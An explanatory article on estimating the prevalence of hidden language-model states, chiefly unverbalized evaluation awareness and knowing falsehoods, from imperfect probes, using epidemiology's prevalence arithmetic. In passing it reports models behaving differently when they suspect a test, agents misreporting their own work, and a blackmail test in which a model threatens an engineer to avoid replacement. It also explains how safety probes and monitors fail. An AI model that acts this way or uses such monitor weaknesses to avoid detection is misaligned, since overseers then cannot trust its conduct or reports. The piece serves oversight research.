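# Estimating how often hidden model states occur using imperfect probes

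## Why the share a probe flags is not the share that has the state

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Between reading one token and producing the next it runs a long numerical computation, and some of what that computation represents never appears in the text. A model can represent the conversation it is in as a safety test, for example, and answer without a word about tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they call it unverbalized when the text gives no sign of it. It is one case of a hidden state, meaning a condition of the model that its output need not reveal. Knowingly stating something false is another. (Engineers also use "hidden state" for the numbers inside a network layer. Those numbers have a second name, activations, which avoids the confusion.)

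Some instruments read a model's activations and flag the transcripts in which a given hidden state seems to be present. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. This is a flagged rate, the share of units (here, transcripts) that an instrument flags. It doesn't by itself show that the model suspected a test about a quarter of the time. People want to know the prevalence, which is the share of units in which the state is really present. The two shares differ unless the instrument's misses and false alarms happen to be equal in number. For a rare state, the flagged rate can easily be several times the prevalence.

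### From activations to a flag

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, relies on the assumption that activations lie further along some direction in that space when the state is present than when it is absent.

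Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare two ways of finding the direction. Difference of means averages the activations from examples with the state, then subtracts the average from examples without it. The probe scores a new activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the products (the dot product). With two dimensions instead of thousands, if the average is (3, 1) with the state and (1, 1) without it, the direction is (2, 0), and a new activation at (2.5, 4) scores 5. The average example with the state scores 6 and the average one without it scores 2, so a score of 5 suggests that the state is present. Logistic regression searches for the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of training examples, then uses the direction at right angles to that boundary.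 The two methods usually produce different directions, so they make different mistakes on the same text.

The probe gives each token a score, but we need one score for the whole transcript. Bajwa and Poesio try three ways of pooling the token scores: keeping only the last token, averaging over all tokens, or training a weighting that gives some tokens more influence than others. A transcript is then flagged if its pooled score is at or above a threshold.

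In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Their training data included pairs of short exchanges in which the assistant is asked whether it knows it is being evaluated. The two exchanges in a pair are identical except that the assistant answers "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. The probe was the difference between the two groups' average activations. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of the probe with the activations at every token of one layer, averaged the results, and compared the average with a threshold. They set the threshold using one labelled collection of test and deployment prompts and kept it for all the others. In four sets of deception tests, the probe flagged between 37% and 100% of the prompts.

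Sparse features start from the other end, without any examples of the state. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a handful of active units chosen from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the activation from them. *BehaviorBox*, a paper that uses one to compare language models, gives the usual encoder formula (*BehaviorBox* (2025)):

f(x) = ReLU(W x + b)

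Each unit takes a weighted sum of its input, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU step). Most units end up at zero on any given token. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for these autoencoders, treats each unit as a yes/no classifier that fires whenever its value exceeds zero, so zero serves roughly as a built-in threshold for a sparse feature. Someone still has to look at the text on which the unit fires and decide what the feature stands for, such as "test scenario".

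A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does not use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that an English description replaces the code. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short text, a second copy turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. The descriptions must still be converted into a yes or no. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 tokens from each response, had another model grade the description at each one, and marked the transcript as aware of a test if any of the 50 passed. They warn that if this method marks one transcript in five as aware, the model may have suspected a test in more of them than that, or in fewer.

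A detector is any of these instruments together with the rule that turns its readings into flags. Two numbers describe its mistakes, and its inner workings hardly matter for what follows.

### The flagged rate as a sum

Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the state that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of transcripts without the state that it does not flag, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. These definitions assume that someone knows whether the state was present in every transcript, which is a large assumption for hidden states. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, define the same quantities for diseases and diagnostic tests. The share of all transcripts that the detector flags corresponds to what epidemiologists call the apparent prevalence.

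Every flag lands either on a transcript that has the state or on one that doesn't. Transcripts with the state make up a share of the collection equal to the prevalence, and the detector flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The remaining share is 1 − prevalence, and there the detector flags a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. Nothing else can produce a flag, so the two products add up to the whole:

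flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the same linear equation from the law of total probability. Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve it for the prevalence.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts have a state, and a probe for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, which would count as a good probe. The probe flags 80 of the 100 transcripts with the state and misses 20. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 transcripts without the state, or 198. In total it flags 278 transcripts, or 2.78%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 80 of the 278 flags are correct, about 29%. Medical writers call this share the positive predictive value, and machine-learning writers call it precision.

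The trouble is the size of the two groups. Two percent is a small fraction, but the probe applies it to 9,900 transcripts, while the 80% applies to only 100. Here is the same probe on collections with other prevalences:

| True prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 2.00% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 2.08% | 4% |
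| 1% | 80 | 198 | 2.78% | 29% |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 9.80% | 82% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 140 | 25.40% | 94% |

The top row deserves a second look. A state that never occurs still produces a flagged rate of 2%, and a tenfold difference between 0.1% and 1% shows up as a move from 2.08% to 2.78%. Rearranging the equation explains why:

flagged rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence

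This is a straight line. It starts at the false positive rate and here climbs by 0.78 of a point for each point of prevalence. If sensitivity were no higher than the false positive rate, the slope would be zero or negative. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, the epidemiologists behind the estimator that Edwards and colleagues review, proposed in 1978 that a procedure deserves the name "test" only when sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate. (The slope is also the quantity that Nguyen and colleagues maximised when they set their threshold.)

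The flagged rate is too high when the state is rare, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and too low when the state is common. For the probe in the table, the two errors balance at a prevalence of about 9.1%. Better specificity lowers this balance point. Challen, Chatzilena and colleagues (2024), in *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence*, put it at 1.2% for a test with the same 80% sensitivity but a false positive rate of only 0.25%. So knowing that a probe makes mistakes isn't enough to tell whether the true prevalence is above or below the flagged rate.

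### Why medicine got there first

Doctors seldom observe a disease directly. They observe a sign that usually goes with it, such as a skin reaction or a blood value. Public health services apply tests for these signs to whole herds and populations, most of whose members are healthy. Someone running a probe over a large set of transcripts is in the same situation, and physicians worked through the arithmetic more than a century ago. *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* (1914) gives the example of a test that is right for 95% of patients with a disease and 95% of those without it, applied to 1,000 feverish patients, 20 of whom have the disease. The test is positive for 19 of those 20 and for 49 of the other 980, so about 70% of the positive results are wrong.

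Researchers do not always act on this knowledge. Lewis and Torgerson cite a review of 69 prevalence studies that had no reliable reference test. None of the studies estimated the true prevalence or indicated how accurate its test was. Lewis and Torgerson's own example is a farm in an English district where bovine tuberculosis is rare. One of 118 cattle reacts to a skin test, and they estimate from this that just under 1% of the herd is infected. The remaining animals then get a blood test with a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 96.5%. An animal that tests positive on the blood test has about a 20% chance of being infected.

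Lewis and Torgerson also insist that a test's accuracy is specific to a population, since the same assay can do well in one herd and badly in another that carries different infections. By contrast, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, hold that only the share of flags that are correct depends on the collection, while sensitivity and the false positive rate carry over from one collection to another. Their evidence about the share of correct flags is strong because they could check the flags against an independent record. They ran one detector over stock-index futures prices to pick out official economic announcements. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, where every candidate was a real announcement, none of the detector's flags was false. On mid-month business days, where about one candidate in ten was real, 81.7% of its flags were false.

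Huang and colleagues' counts give less support to the claim that error rates are stable. The detector caught 90% of the real announcements on the Federal Reserve's dates but only about two thirds of them in the other collections. Huang and colleagues used the equation to predict the share of finds that were correct and came within a few percent, but they used each collection's own sensitivity. Lewis and Torgerson's rule looks safer for probes, because their makers often measure errors on short, artificial pairs of prompts and then apply the probe to long, untidy transcripts.

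### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on probes often lead with a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the state scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect ordering. Bajwa and Poesio note that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their absolute values.

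The definition of AUROC uses one example from each group, so AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its AUROC is the same whether attacks make up 1% or 0.01% of the traffic, but the share of its interventions that are correct falls from 47.6% to 0.9%.

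The threshold is also left out, along with the sensitivity and specificity that the equation needs. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the probe in the worked example has an AUROC of about 0.98. With the same probe and the same 10,000 transcripts, changing only the threshold changes the flagged rate. It is 1.1% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 2.8% at 2%, and 5.8% at 5%, while the prevalence stays at 1%. A published flagged rate therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold, which is a source of error separate from the false readings at any one threshold.

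Real scores need not follow bell curves, and a probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect when AI agents made false claims about their own work, using the activations of a second model that read the agents' transcripts. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the transcripts that contained such claims. At 2%, it caught 56.8%. Both detection rates are rough because the test had only 37 positive transcripts. They also can't be used directly in the equation, because Zhang and colleagues count detections per transcript and false alarms per turn.

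Drift is a third source of error. A probe's error rates can change after they are measured because the text or the model has changed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold set to give at most 10% false positives on one sample of agent transcripts gave 18.67% on the test sample. Changes to the model can have a larger effect. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes that flag harmful prompts, along with their thresholds, and replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the order of the scores, and therefore AUROC, unchanged, but still pushes harmless prompts over the threshold.

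With those two false positive rates in the worked example, and prevalence still at 1% and sensitivity at 80%, the flagged rate is 1.8% before the update and 15.8% after it. The flagged rate rises nearly ninefold even though the state has become no more common.

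## Deciding what counts as one occurrence

The equation for the flagged rate assumes that every transcript either has the state or lacks it, so we need a rule that decides which. Epidemiologists call such a rule a case definition. *Measures of Occurrence*, a set of epidemiology course notes, says it should specify the method for identifying a case, the boundary between a case and a non-case, and the unit of analysis, such as a person or a household. For a hidden state, we also have to specify the exact state and the collection of transcripts we are counting in. Correcting for a detector's errors can't replace these choices, because two teams with flawless detectors could correctly report different prevalences if they used different definitions.

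### Which state, and when

"Evaluation awareness" covers at least two states. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, separate recognising a test question from recognising an intent to evaluate. A model can see that a multiple-choice item comes from an exam without suspecting that anyone is checking its conduct. It can also suspect a staged request that looks nothing like an exam. Donnelly and colleagues had another model read what Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, wrote in response to several sets of prompts and label each kind of recognition:

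| Prompts | Recognises a test question | Recognises an intent to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| SG-Bench (harmful requests with jailbreaks) | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 7.5% | 9.5% |

The puzzles rank first in one column and near the bottom in the other. These shares cover only what the model put into words, but the same choice arises when a probe reads its activations. The right-hand column probably matters more for safety testing, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave better than usual.

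The definition has to refer to what the model recognised, wherever the prompt came from. The WildChat row illustrates the risk of counting every benchmark prompt as a case and every user's prompt as a non-case. Donnelly and colleagues point out that users sometimes test a model themselves by trying jailbreaks on it, and that a model may take a benchmark item for an ordinary request.

The definition of an occurrence also has to refer to a time. Donnelly and colleagues write E(x, y<sub><t</sub>) = 1 when awareness is active at step t, given the prompt x and the tokens y generated before that step. They count a response as aware if E equals 1 at any step. Epidemiologists would call the share of such responses a period prevalence, the proportion of people who are cases at any time within a stated period. A single examination gives a point prevalence, which misses people whose condition comes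 and goes. BMJ's *Epidemiology for the uninitiated* gives the example of low back pain, which 33.6% of a sample of British women in their thirties had at some time within 12 months. A detector that reads one token per turn gives something close to a point prevalence, while one that searches a whole transcript is meant to measure a period prevalence.

### Fifty tokens from each transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the second approach in their NLA study of Claude Opus 4.6. They drew 50 tokens at random from all the model's turns in a transcript, leaving out tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software), and a single passing description was enough to flag the transcript. They sampled because an NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so even 50 readings take some 25,000 tokens per transcript.

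The grader passed a description if it referred to a benchmark or a test, and failed it if it only described the task's format or subject. For instance, it passed "consistent with swebench task format" but failed "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader. The grader therefore applies the rule much as the researchers would, but this agreement is not evidence that the descriptions are true of the model.

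This rule produced the 26% that Anthropic reports for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. It was under 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a figure above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's text showed no awareness of being tested.

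Some of the descriptions for SWE-bench name the benchmark, which is enough to pass. Apart from any detector errors, a good part of the 26% may therefore reflect the model recognizing a well-known set of problems, which is closer to the left-hand column of the table above than to a suspicion of being watched.

As a control, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It flagged two of them, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the flags reflected that topic rather than a belief that the model was being evaluated. The researchers treat 4% as a rough noise floor, but a long-run rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 14% could plausibly produce two flags in 50.

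Probes can also undercount. Anthropic's blackmail test checks whether a model will use an engineer's affair to threaten him when it learns that he is about to replace it. The NLA found awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. It should have found at least as many, because a transcript with such a statement has the state on almost any definition. But the responses ran to several thousand tokens, and the written suspicion took up only a small part of them. If 1% of a response's tokens carry a sign of awareness, a random sample of 50 tokens misses all of them about 60% of the time.

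Sampling more tokens would help only partly, because the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention a test either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and the figures uncalibrated. They recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions. Such comparisons also require assumptions.

### How small errors add up

The any-of-50 rule has a price that is easy to work out. Let f be the false positive rate for a single token, meaning the chance that the detector flags it in a transcript without the state. The chance that it stays quiet on that token is 1 − f. If the errors on different tokens are independent, the chance that it stays quiet on all k tokens is (1 − f) multiplied by itself k times. A false alarm on the transcript is everything else:

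transcript false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

With k = 50 and f = 0.08%, this gives 1 − 0.9992<sup>50</sup>, or about 4%. A detector that errs on one token in 1,250 would thus flag as many transcripts as the NLA flagged among the Claude Code controls. The rate climbs quickly with either number:

| False positive rate per token | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
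| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.08% | 3.9% | 33.0% | 98.2% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | 100% |

A check on single descriptions can therefore find few or no false alarms even when the rule wrongly flags many transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, a sample of 186 descriptions would contain 0.15 false alarms on average, so most samples of that size would contain none. At a rate of 1%, the sample would still contain only about two, but the rule would flag four in ten of the transcripts that lack the state.

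The formula fails where errors cluster, and in transcripts they usually do. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so whatever misleads the detector at one token, such as a conversation about designing evaluations, tends to mislead it at the next. Without independence, we know only that the transcript rate lies between f and k × f. It equals f if the detector always errs on either all of a transcript's tokens or none of them, and k × f if it never errs on more than one token per transcript. For f = 0.08% and k = 50, the range is 0.08% to 4%.

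Inferring the token rate from the transcript rate is just as uncertain. If 25 of the 50 descriptions had passed the grader in each of the two flagged Claude Code transcripts, the token rate would be 50 in 2,500, or 2%. That is 25 times the rate the formula gives for the same 4% of transcripts. Measuring false positives on whole transcripts, with the any-of-k rule already applied, is safer than computing them from errors on single tokens.

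Transcript length matters for the same reason. A detector that reads every token has more chances to err in a longer transcript, so it flags long transcripts more often even if the state is no more common in them. Fixing k at 50 removes this effect, but the detector can then easily miss a brief suspicion in a long response, as seen in the blackmail test.

### Highest score, average score, last score

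A probe gives each token a score instead of a yes or no, so there are more ways to combine the readings. The options in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) include the average score, the last token's score, the highest score, the highest average over any window of a fixed length, and a weighted sum that gives high-scoring tokens more weight. Comparing the highest score with a threshold is the same as the any-of-k rule, since the highest score passes exactly when at least one score does.

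The rules give different counts on real text. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tracked a probe's score on a running average of activations while models wrote answers. In some answers without an error, the score briefly rose above the threshold near the start and then settled below it. A rule that counts any crossing would flag those answers, but a rule based on the final average would not.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest effects of length. The researchers built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a request is a property of the prompt rather than a hidden state, but the arithmetic is the same. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts, then tested it on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe, which added up the highest values from 20 separate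 scorers, had a false positive rate of 1.12% on short prompts and 82.14% on long ones. A probe that took a plain average had a false positive rate of 1.05% on short prompts and 0.5% on long ones, but it missed 99.13% of the attacks in long prompts, compared with 13.69% in short ones, because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average across a million tokens. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. On long prompts, it flagged 1.23% of the harmless ones and missed 3.03% of the attacks.

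Average scores are noisier for short texts because they average over fewer tokens. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) calculates the effect for detectors of AI-written text. A threshold that gives 5% false positives on 200-token texts lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average score for human writing. At 10 tokens, the scores spread √20, or about 4.5, times as widely, so the same threshold lies only 0.37 standard deviations above the average, and 36% of human texts should exceed it. The measured rate was 29.4%. With a different score, short human texts scored lower, and the false positive rate fell. The direction of the error therefore depends on the score, and a detector's makers have to check it at the text lengths they intend to count.

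The choice of which tokens to read can change the reported share even when every text keeps the same label. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes this effect in probes for whether a model takes a statement to be true. The two texts in each of its example pairs gave matching activations up to the last token. After averaging over tokens, the difference between the two texts was therefore the last token's difference divided by the statement's length, so long statements counted for less. Reading only the last token removed this division. On a standard collection of true and false statements, the share that the probe classified as true fell from 66% to 55%, although AUROC for this type of probe rose by only 0.022.

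A direction also works best on the kind of token it was fitted on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the highest score. AUROC was lower in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. But the last token isn't always the right place to probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six open models for the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones. In Nemotron3-49B, probes on the last token could distinguish the two only in the earliest layers, while probes on an average over all tokens could also do so in the middle layers. Probing only the last token would therefore have wrongly suggested that the middle layers don't represent the difference.

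### One audit, three rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, includes figures that show how the unit of count can affect an estimate. It describes an automated audit in which another AI system puts the model through invented scenarios and looks for misconduct. The researchers applied the description-writing half of an NLA to one token per turn, the colon just before the model's reply. They graded each description for signs of awareness and separately graded the reply for awareness expressed in words.

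Of the turns, 83.0% showed no awareness of either kind, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page of notes on the card, breaks down the 7.6% using the card's chart: 6.5% showed awareness only in the description, 0.8% only in the reply, and 0.3% in both. So the descriptions showed awareness in roughly a quarter of the turns in which the model voiced a suspicion. A reading taken before the reply can't detect a suspicion that forms while the model is writing.

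The audit can split an investigation into several branches, each of which the model sees as a separate conversation. Unverbalized awareness appeared in 28.7% of these branches and in a majority of the full investigations.

All three rates come from the same model and instrument. A turn counts if its own reading is positive, a branch counts if any of its turns does, and an investigation counts if any turn in any of its branches does. This is the any-of-k rule applied to turns instead of tokens, though here the flags may well be correct. If 6.5% of turns have the state and turns are independent, a branch of five turns has a 28.5% chance of having it at least once, and an investigation of 11 turns has a 52% chance. Turns in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so the real conversations would have to be longer to give the same shares. Anthropic also notes that another cause is a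 later "debrief" in some investigations, which discusses evaluation openly, so the model's awareness there isn't a hidden suspicion.

The rate by branch is needed to find how many test conversations ran on an unsuspecting model, while the rate by turn measures how much of the model's activity is accompanied by suspicion. Using the rate by turn, 7.6%, to answer the first question would make the problem look about a quarter of its actual size.

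The same care applies to the controls. In the Mythos Preview control, which covered about 2,700 turns in 465 Claude Code transcripts, the descriptions showed awareness in seven turns (0.3%) and the model's text showed it in none. The NLA study of Claude Opus 4.6 found a rate more than ten times as high, 4%, but it counted transcripts instead of turns. The seven turns could come from as many as seven transcripts, or 1.5% of the 465. The Opus 4.6 study also took up to 50 readings from each transcript, while the Mythos Preview control took about six. Comparing these figures with those for a later model, such as Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026), also requires checking that the units match.

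The estimate also depends on which transcripts are included. Anthropic had a model remove the audits in which the scenario or the system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring. This is sensible, but it means that the 7.6% covers only audits without such explicit mentions. Unverbalized awareness was far more common in some scenarios than in others, including threats of shutdown and high-stakes tasks with a lot of autonomy, so the overall rate depends on how many of each kind the auditors wrote. If shutdown scenarios produced awareness in 30% of turns and all others in 5%, the total would be 7.5% when one turn in ten came from a shutdown scenario and 10% when two in ten did, even though the model behaved the same way in each kind of scenario. Anthropic also warns that spurious awareness could be more common in real deployments with higher stakes than it was in the Claude Code transcripts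 used as controls.

The grader couldn't classify 9.4% of turns. If none of them had the state, the rate by turn is 7.6%, and if all did, it is 17.0%. Leaving them out gives 8.4%, but this assumes that ambiguous turns resemble clear ones, which is hard to believe when their ambiguity already sets them apart. The range is wider when the unit is a branch. For branches of five independent turns, the rate is 29% if we count only the clear cases of unverbalized awareness and 58% if we add the ambiguous turns. More data wouldn't narrow this range, because we already know how many turns are ambiguous but not how to classify them.

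### Where to cut a matter of degree

Some of those turns may be ambiguous because suspicion comes in degrees. A model can consider it remotely possible, likely, or almost certain that it is being tested, and no point on that scale marks where awareness begins. Similarly, according to BMJ, the real question about most acquired diseases in a population is how much of the disease a person has. Blood pressure is the standard example. The risk of a fatal heart attack rises with it, and there is no level below which differences in blood pressure stop affecting the risk. Doctors still pick a cut-off because they have to decide whom to treat.

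The prevalence of test awareness can depend heavily on the credence chosen as the cut-off. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test in each of 100 transcripts. The prevalence is 100% if awareness means a credence above 10%, but zero if it means a credence above 50%. The average credence is 20%, the same as for a model that is certain of a test in 20 transcripts and has no suspicion in the other 80. A detector could flag 20% of transcripts from either model, and a poor detector could do so even for a model that never suspects a test.

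Heidari and colleagues measured how often models expressed awareness in words. They collected 3,000 responses from each of six models to prompts from a test of honesty, and had GPT-5.4 grade them from 0 to 3, where 1 meant weak or ambiguous signs, 2 explicit awareness, and 3 a change of strategy because of it. For Olmo3-32B, 6.10% of responses (183) scored 1 or more, but only 0.13% (four) scored 2 or more. Olmo3-32B had a higher rate than its smaller sibling Olmo3-7B at the lower cut-off, 6.10% to 3.23%, but a lower rate at the higher one, 0.13% to 0.20%, although four responses against six are too few to rank the models. The grader was also told to choose the lower category when in doubt, which further affects what counts as an occurrence.

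BMJ describes four ways to place a cut-off, and they carry over to hidden states unevenly. A statistical cut-off calls a value abnormal if it is far enough from the average. It is useless for prevalence, because it fixes the answer in advance: if "aware" means a probe score in the top 5%, then 5% of transcripts are aware in any collection and for any model. (Anthropic used the top 5% of a probe's scores for Mythos Preview, but only to pick out examples.)

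A clinical cut-off is set where symptoms become more frequent. In a study of hip arthritis, it was a joint space of less than 2 mm on an X-ray. The counterpart for evaluation awareness would be the degree of suspicion at which the model starts to behave differently. This is the most attractive option for safety work, but it may be hard to carry out. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that drew a lot of unverbalized awareness and the rest. But when the researchers suppressed an earlier version of the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. So the state seems to affect behaviour, but nobody has found a level at which the effect begins.

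A prognostic cut-off depends on what happens later, such as whether the model's output goes on to mention that it may be in a test. The fourth kind, an operational cut-off, is set by a decision. A laboratory might discard a test result when the model's credence that it is being tested exceeds 50%, and would then count the model as "aware" above that level. This cut-off is arbitrary, as is a blood pressure threshold for treatment, but other people can apply it and see what would change if it moved.

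Any definition of an occurrence has to leave little to the reader's judgment. BMJ contrasts a cardiology textbook, in which a certain heartbeat "commonly" lasts 0.12 to 0.16 seconds and has a "large" wave, with a survey code that specifies a minimum duration and the leads in which to measure it. Two people could apply the textbook's description to the same tracings and count different numbers of cases. "Shows signs of evaluation awareness" is similarly vague. A definition closer to the survey code might be "in at least one of the model's turns, before its reply begins, the model gives a probability above 50% to the statement that someone is testing its conduct." No existing detector measures that probability directly, but the definition does specify what would count as a hit or a miss.

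## Measuring a probe's errors when the state cannot be observed

Even with a precise definition of the state, we can measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity only on transcripts where we already know whether the state is present. The maker of a blood test can compare its results with a biopsy, but no comparable test shows whether a language model suspects it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the model's true belief is unobservable, so they have no reference against which to check the NLA's readings of evaluation awareness.

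Because the state cannot be observed, researchers measure a probe's errors against reference labels, which they treat as true. The labelled units form a validation set. Any published sensitivity or specificity for a probe is a rate of agreement with these labels, so it can't be more trustworthy than the labels are.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. The evidence for a belief is then the model's behaviour across many situations, so a single transcript provides little evidence. We can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming that it wants food or safety, but this is harder with a language model because we are usually unsure of its goals too.

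### Three grounds for attributing a belief

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed labels for a large collection of knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements that the model itself believes to be false. They accept that a model believes something if any one of these conditions holds:

1. The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result that states it.
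2. The context pressures the model to deny it, but the model affirms it with high probability after a minimal edit that removes the pressure and leaves no competing incentive.
3. The model does well on training data that it could not have predicted well without taking it to be true.

A falsehood is contextual if the belief rests on the first condition. For example, a tool reports that a payment failed, and the model tells the user that it went through. The transcript is enough to determine the label, which is the same for every model. Hollinsworth and colleagues call all other knowing falsehoods introspective, because labelling them requires knowledge of the particular model. Well-known facts fall in between, since any competent model will have learned them.

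Contextual labels are easy to obtain, but they cover the cases where a probe is least needed, because a careful reader could count those without one. They can also be wrong about what the model believes if it overlooked the tool result in a long context. Most of the states people want to count are introspective, and a probe's error rates on contextual states need not hold for them.

### Prompts written to induce the state

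A common way to build a validation set is to write some prompts that should put the model in the state and others that should not. Each label then records what the prompt was meant to do, and the model may not respond as intended.

Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty. The model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The system prompt mentions an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions and assured the President that all was well. Under MASK, this would count as a lie, but speaking a false line as part of a role isn't lying. When the researchers told the model that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher. A probe fitted to these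 "lies" could therefore be detecting role-play or suspicion of a test.

A validation set can also mislabel an honest statement as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini is being honest when it says it is Qwen, and a validation set that labels the statement a lie will count a probe's correct classification as an error.

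Even if the labels are correct, a probe can match them by detecting something other than the intended state. In one audit, a researcher trained a linear probe to detect whether a model believed that someone was monitoring it. The probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.00. When the researcher deleted one tag from the prompts, AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference. The researcher concluded that the probe was responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to a belief.

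That conclusion is plausible but slightly too strong. The tag was also the model's evidence that it was being observed, so deleting it may have removed the belief along with the wording. A better test would separate the two, for instance by keeping the tag but telling the model to ignore it, or by announcing the monitoring in other words. The audit does establish that the AUROC of 1.00 is not evidence of how the probe would perform on transcripts without the tag, which include nearly all the transcripts anyone would want to count.

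Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how to rule out such shortcuts in advance. In one of their tasks, an ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. Every false position is the true end of some other path, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, and a probe given only the position scores 0.500. On short paths, a probe on the model's activations scored 0.70. On long paths, which the model could not follow, the probe scored 0.58, and they concluded that there was essentially nothing for it to find.

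They also found that labels based on rules of thumb can create an apparent signal. When models wrote free-form answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes. A probe for a hidden state should at least beat a classifier that sees only the text.

The labels in these tasks are exact, but they record the correct answer, not the model's belief. In a logic task, a small model declared all 1,200 proposed conclusions valid when half were not. A probe separated the valid ones from the invalid ones at 0.96. The model's own output scores for "YES" and "NO" also ranked the conclusions well (0.89), but every score fell on the "YES" side. Villuri and colleagues trace most of the failure to this offset. These results don't establish that the 600 wrong answers were knowing falsehoods, because a badly placed cut-off is a more modest explanation and the labels don't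 show whether the model had any belief to contradict.

### Asking when there is no reason to lie

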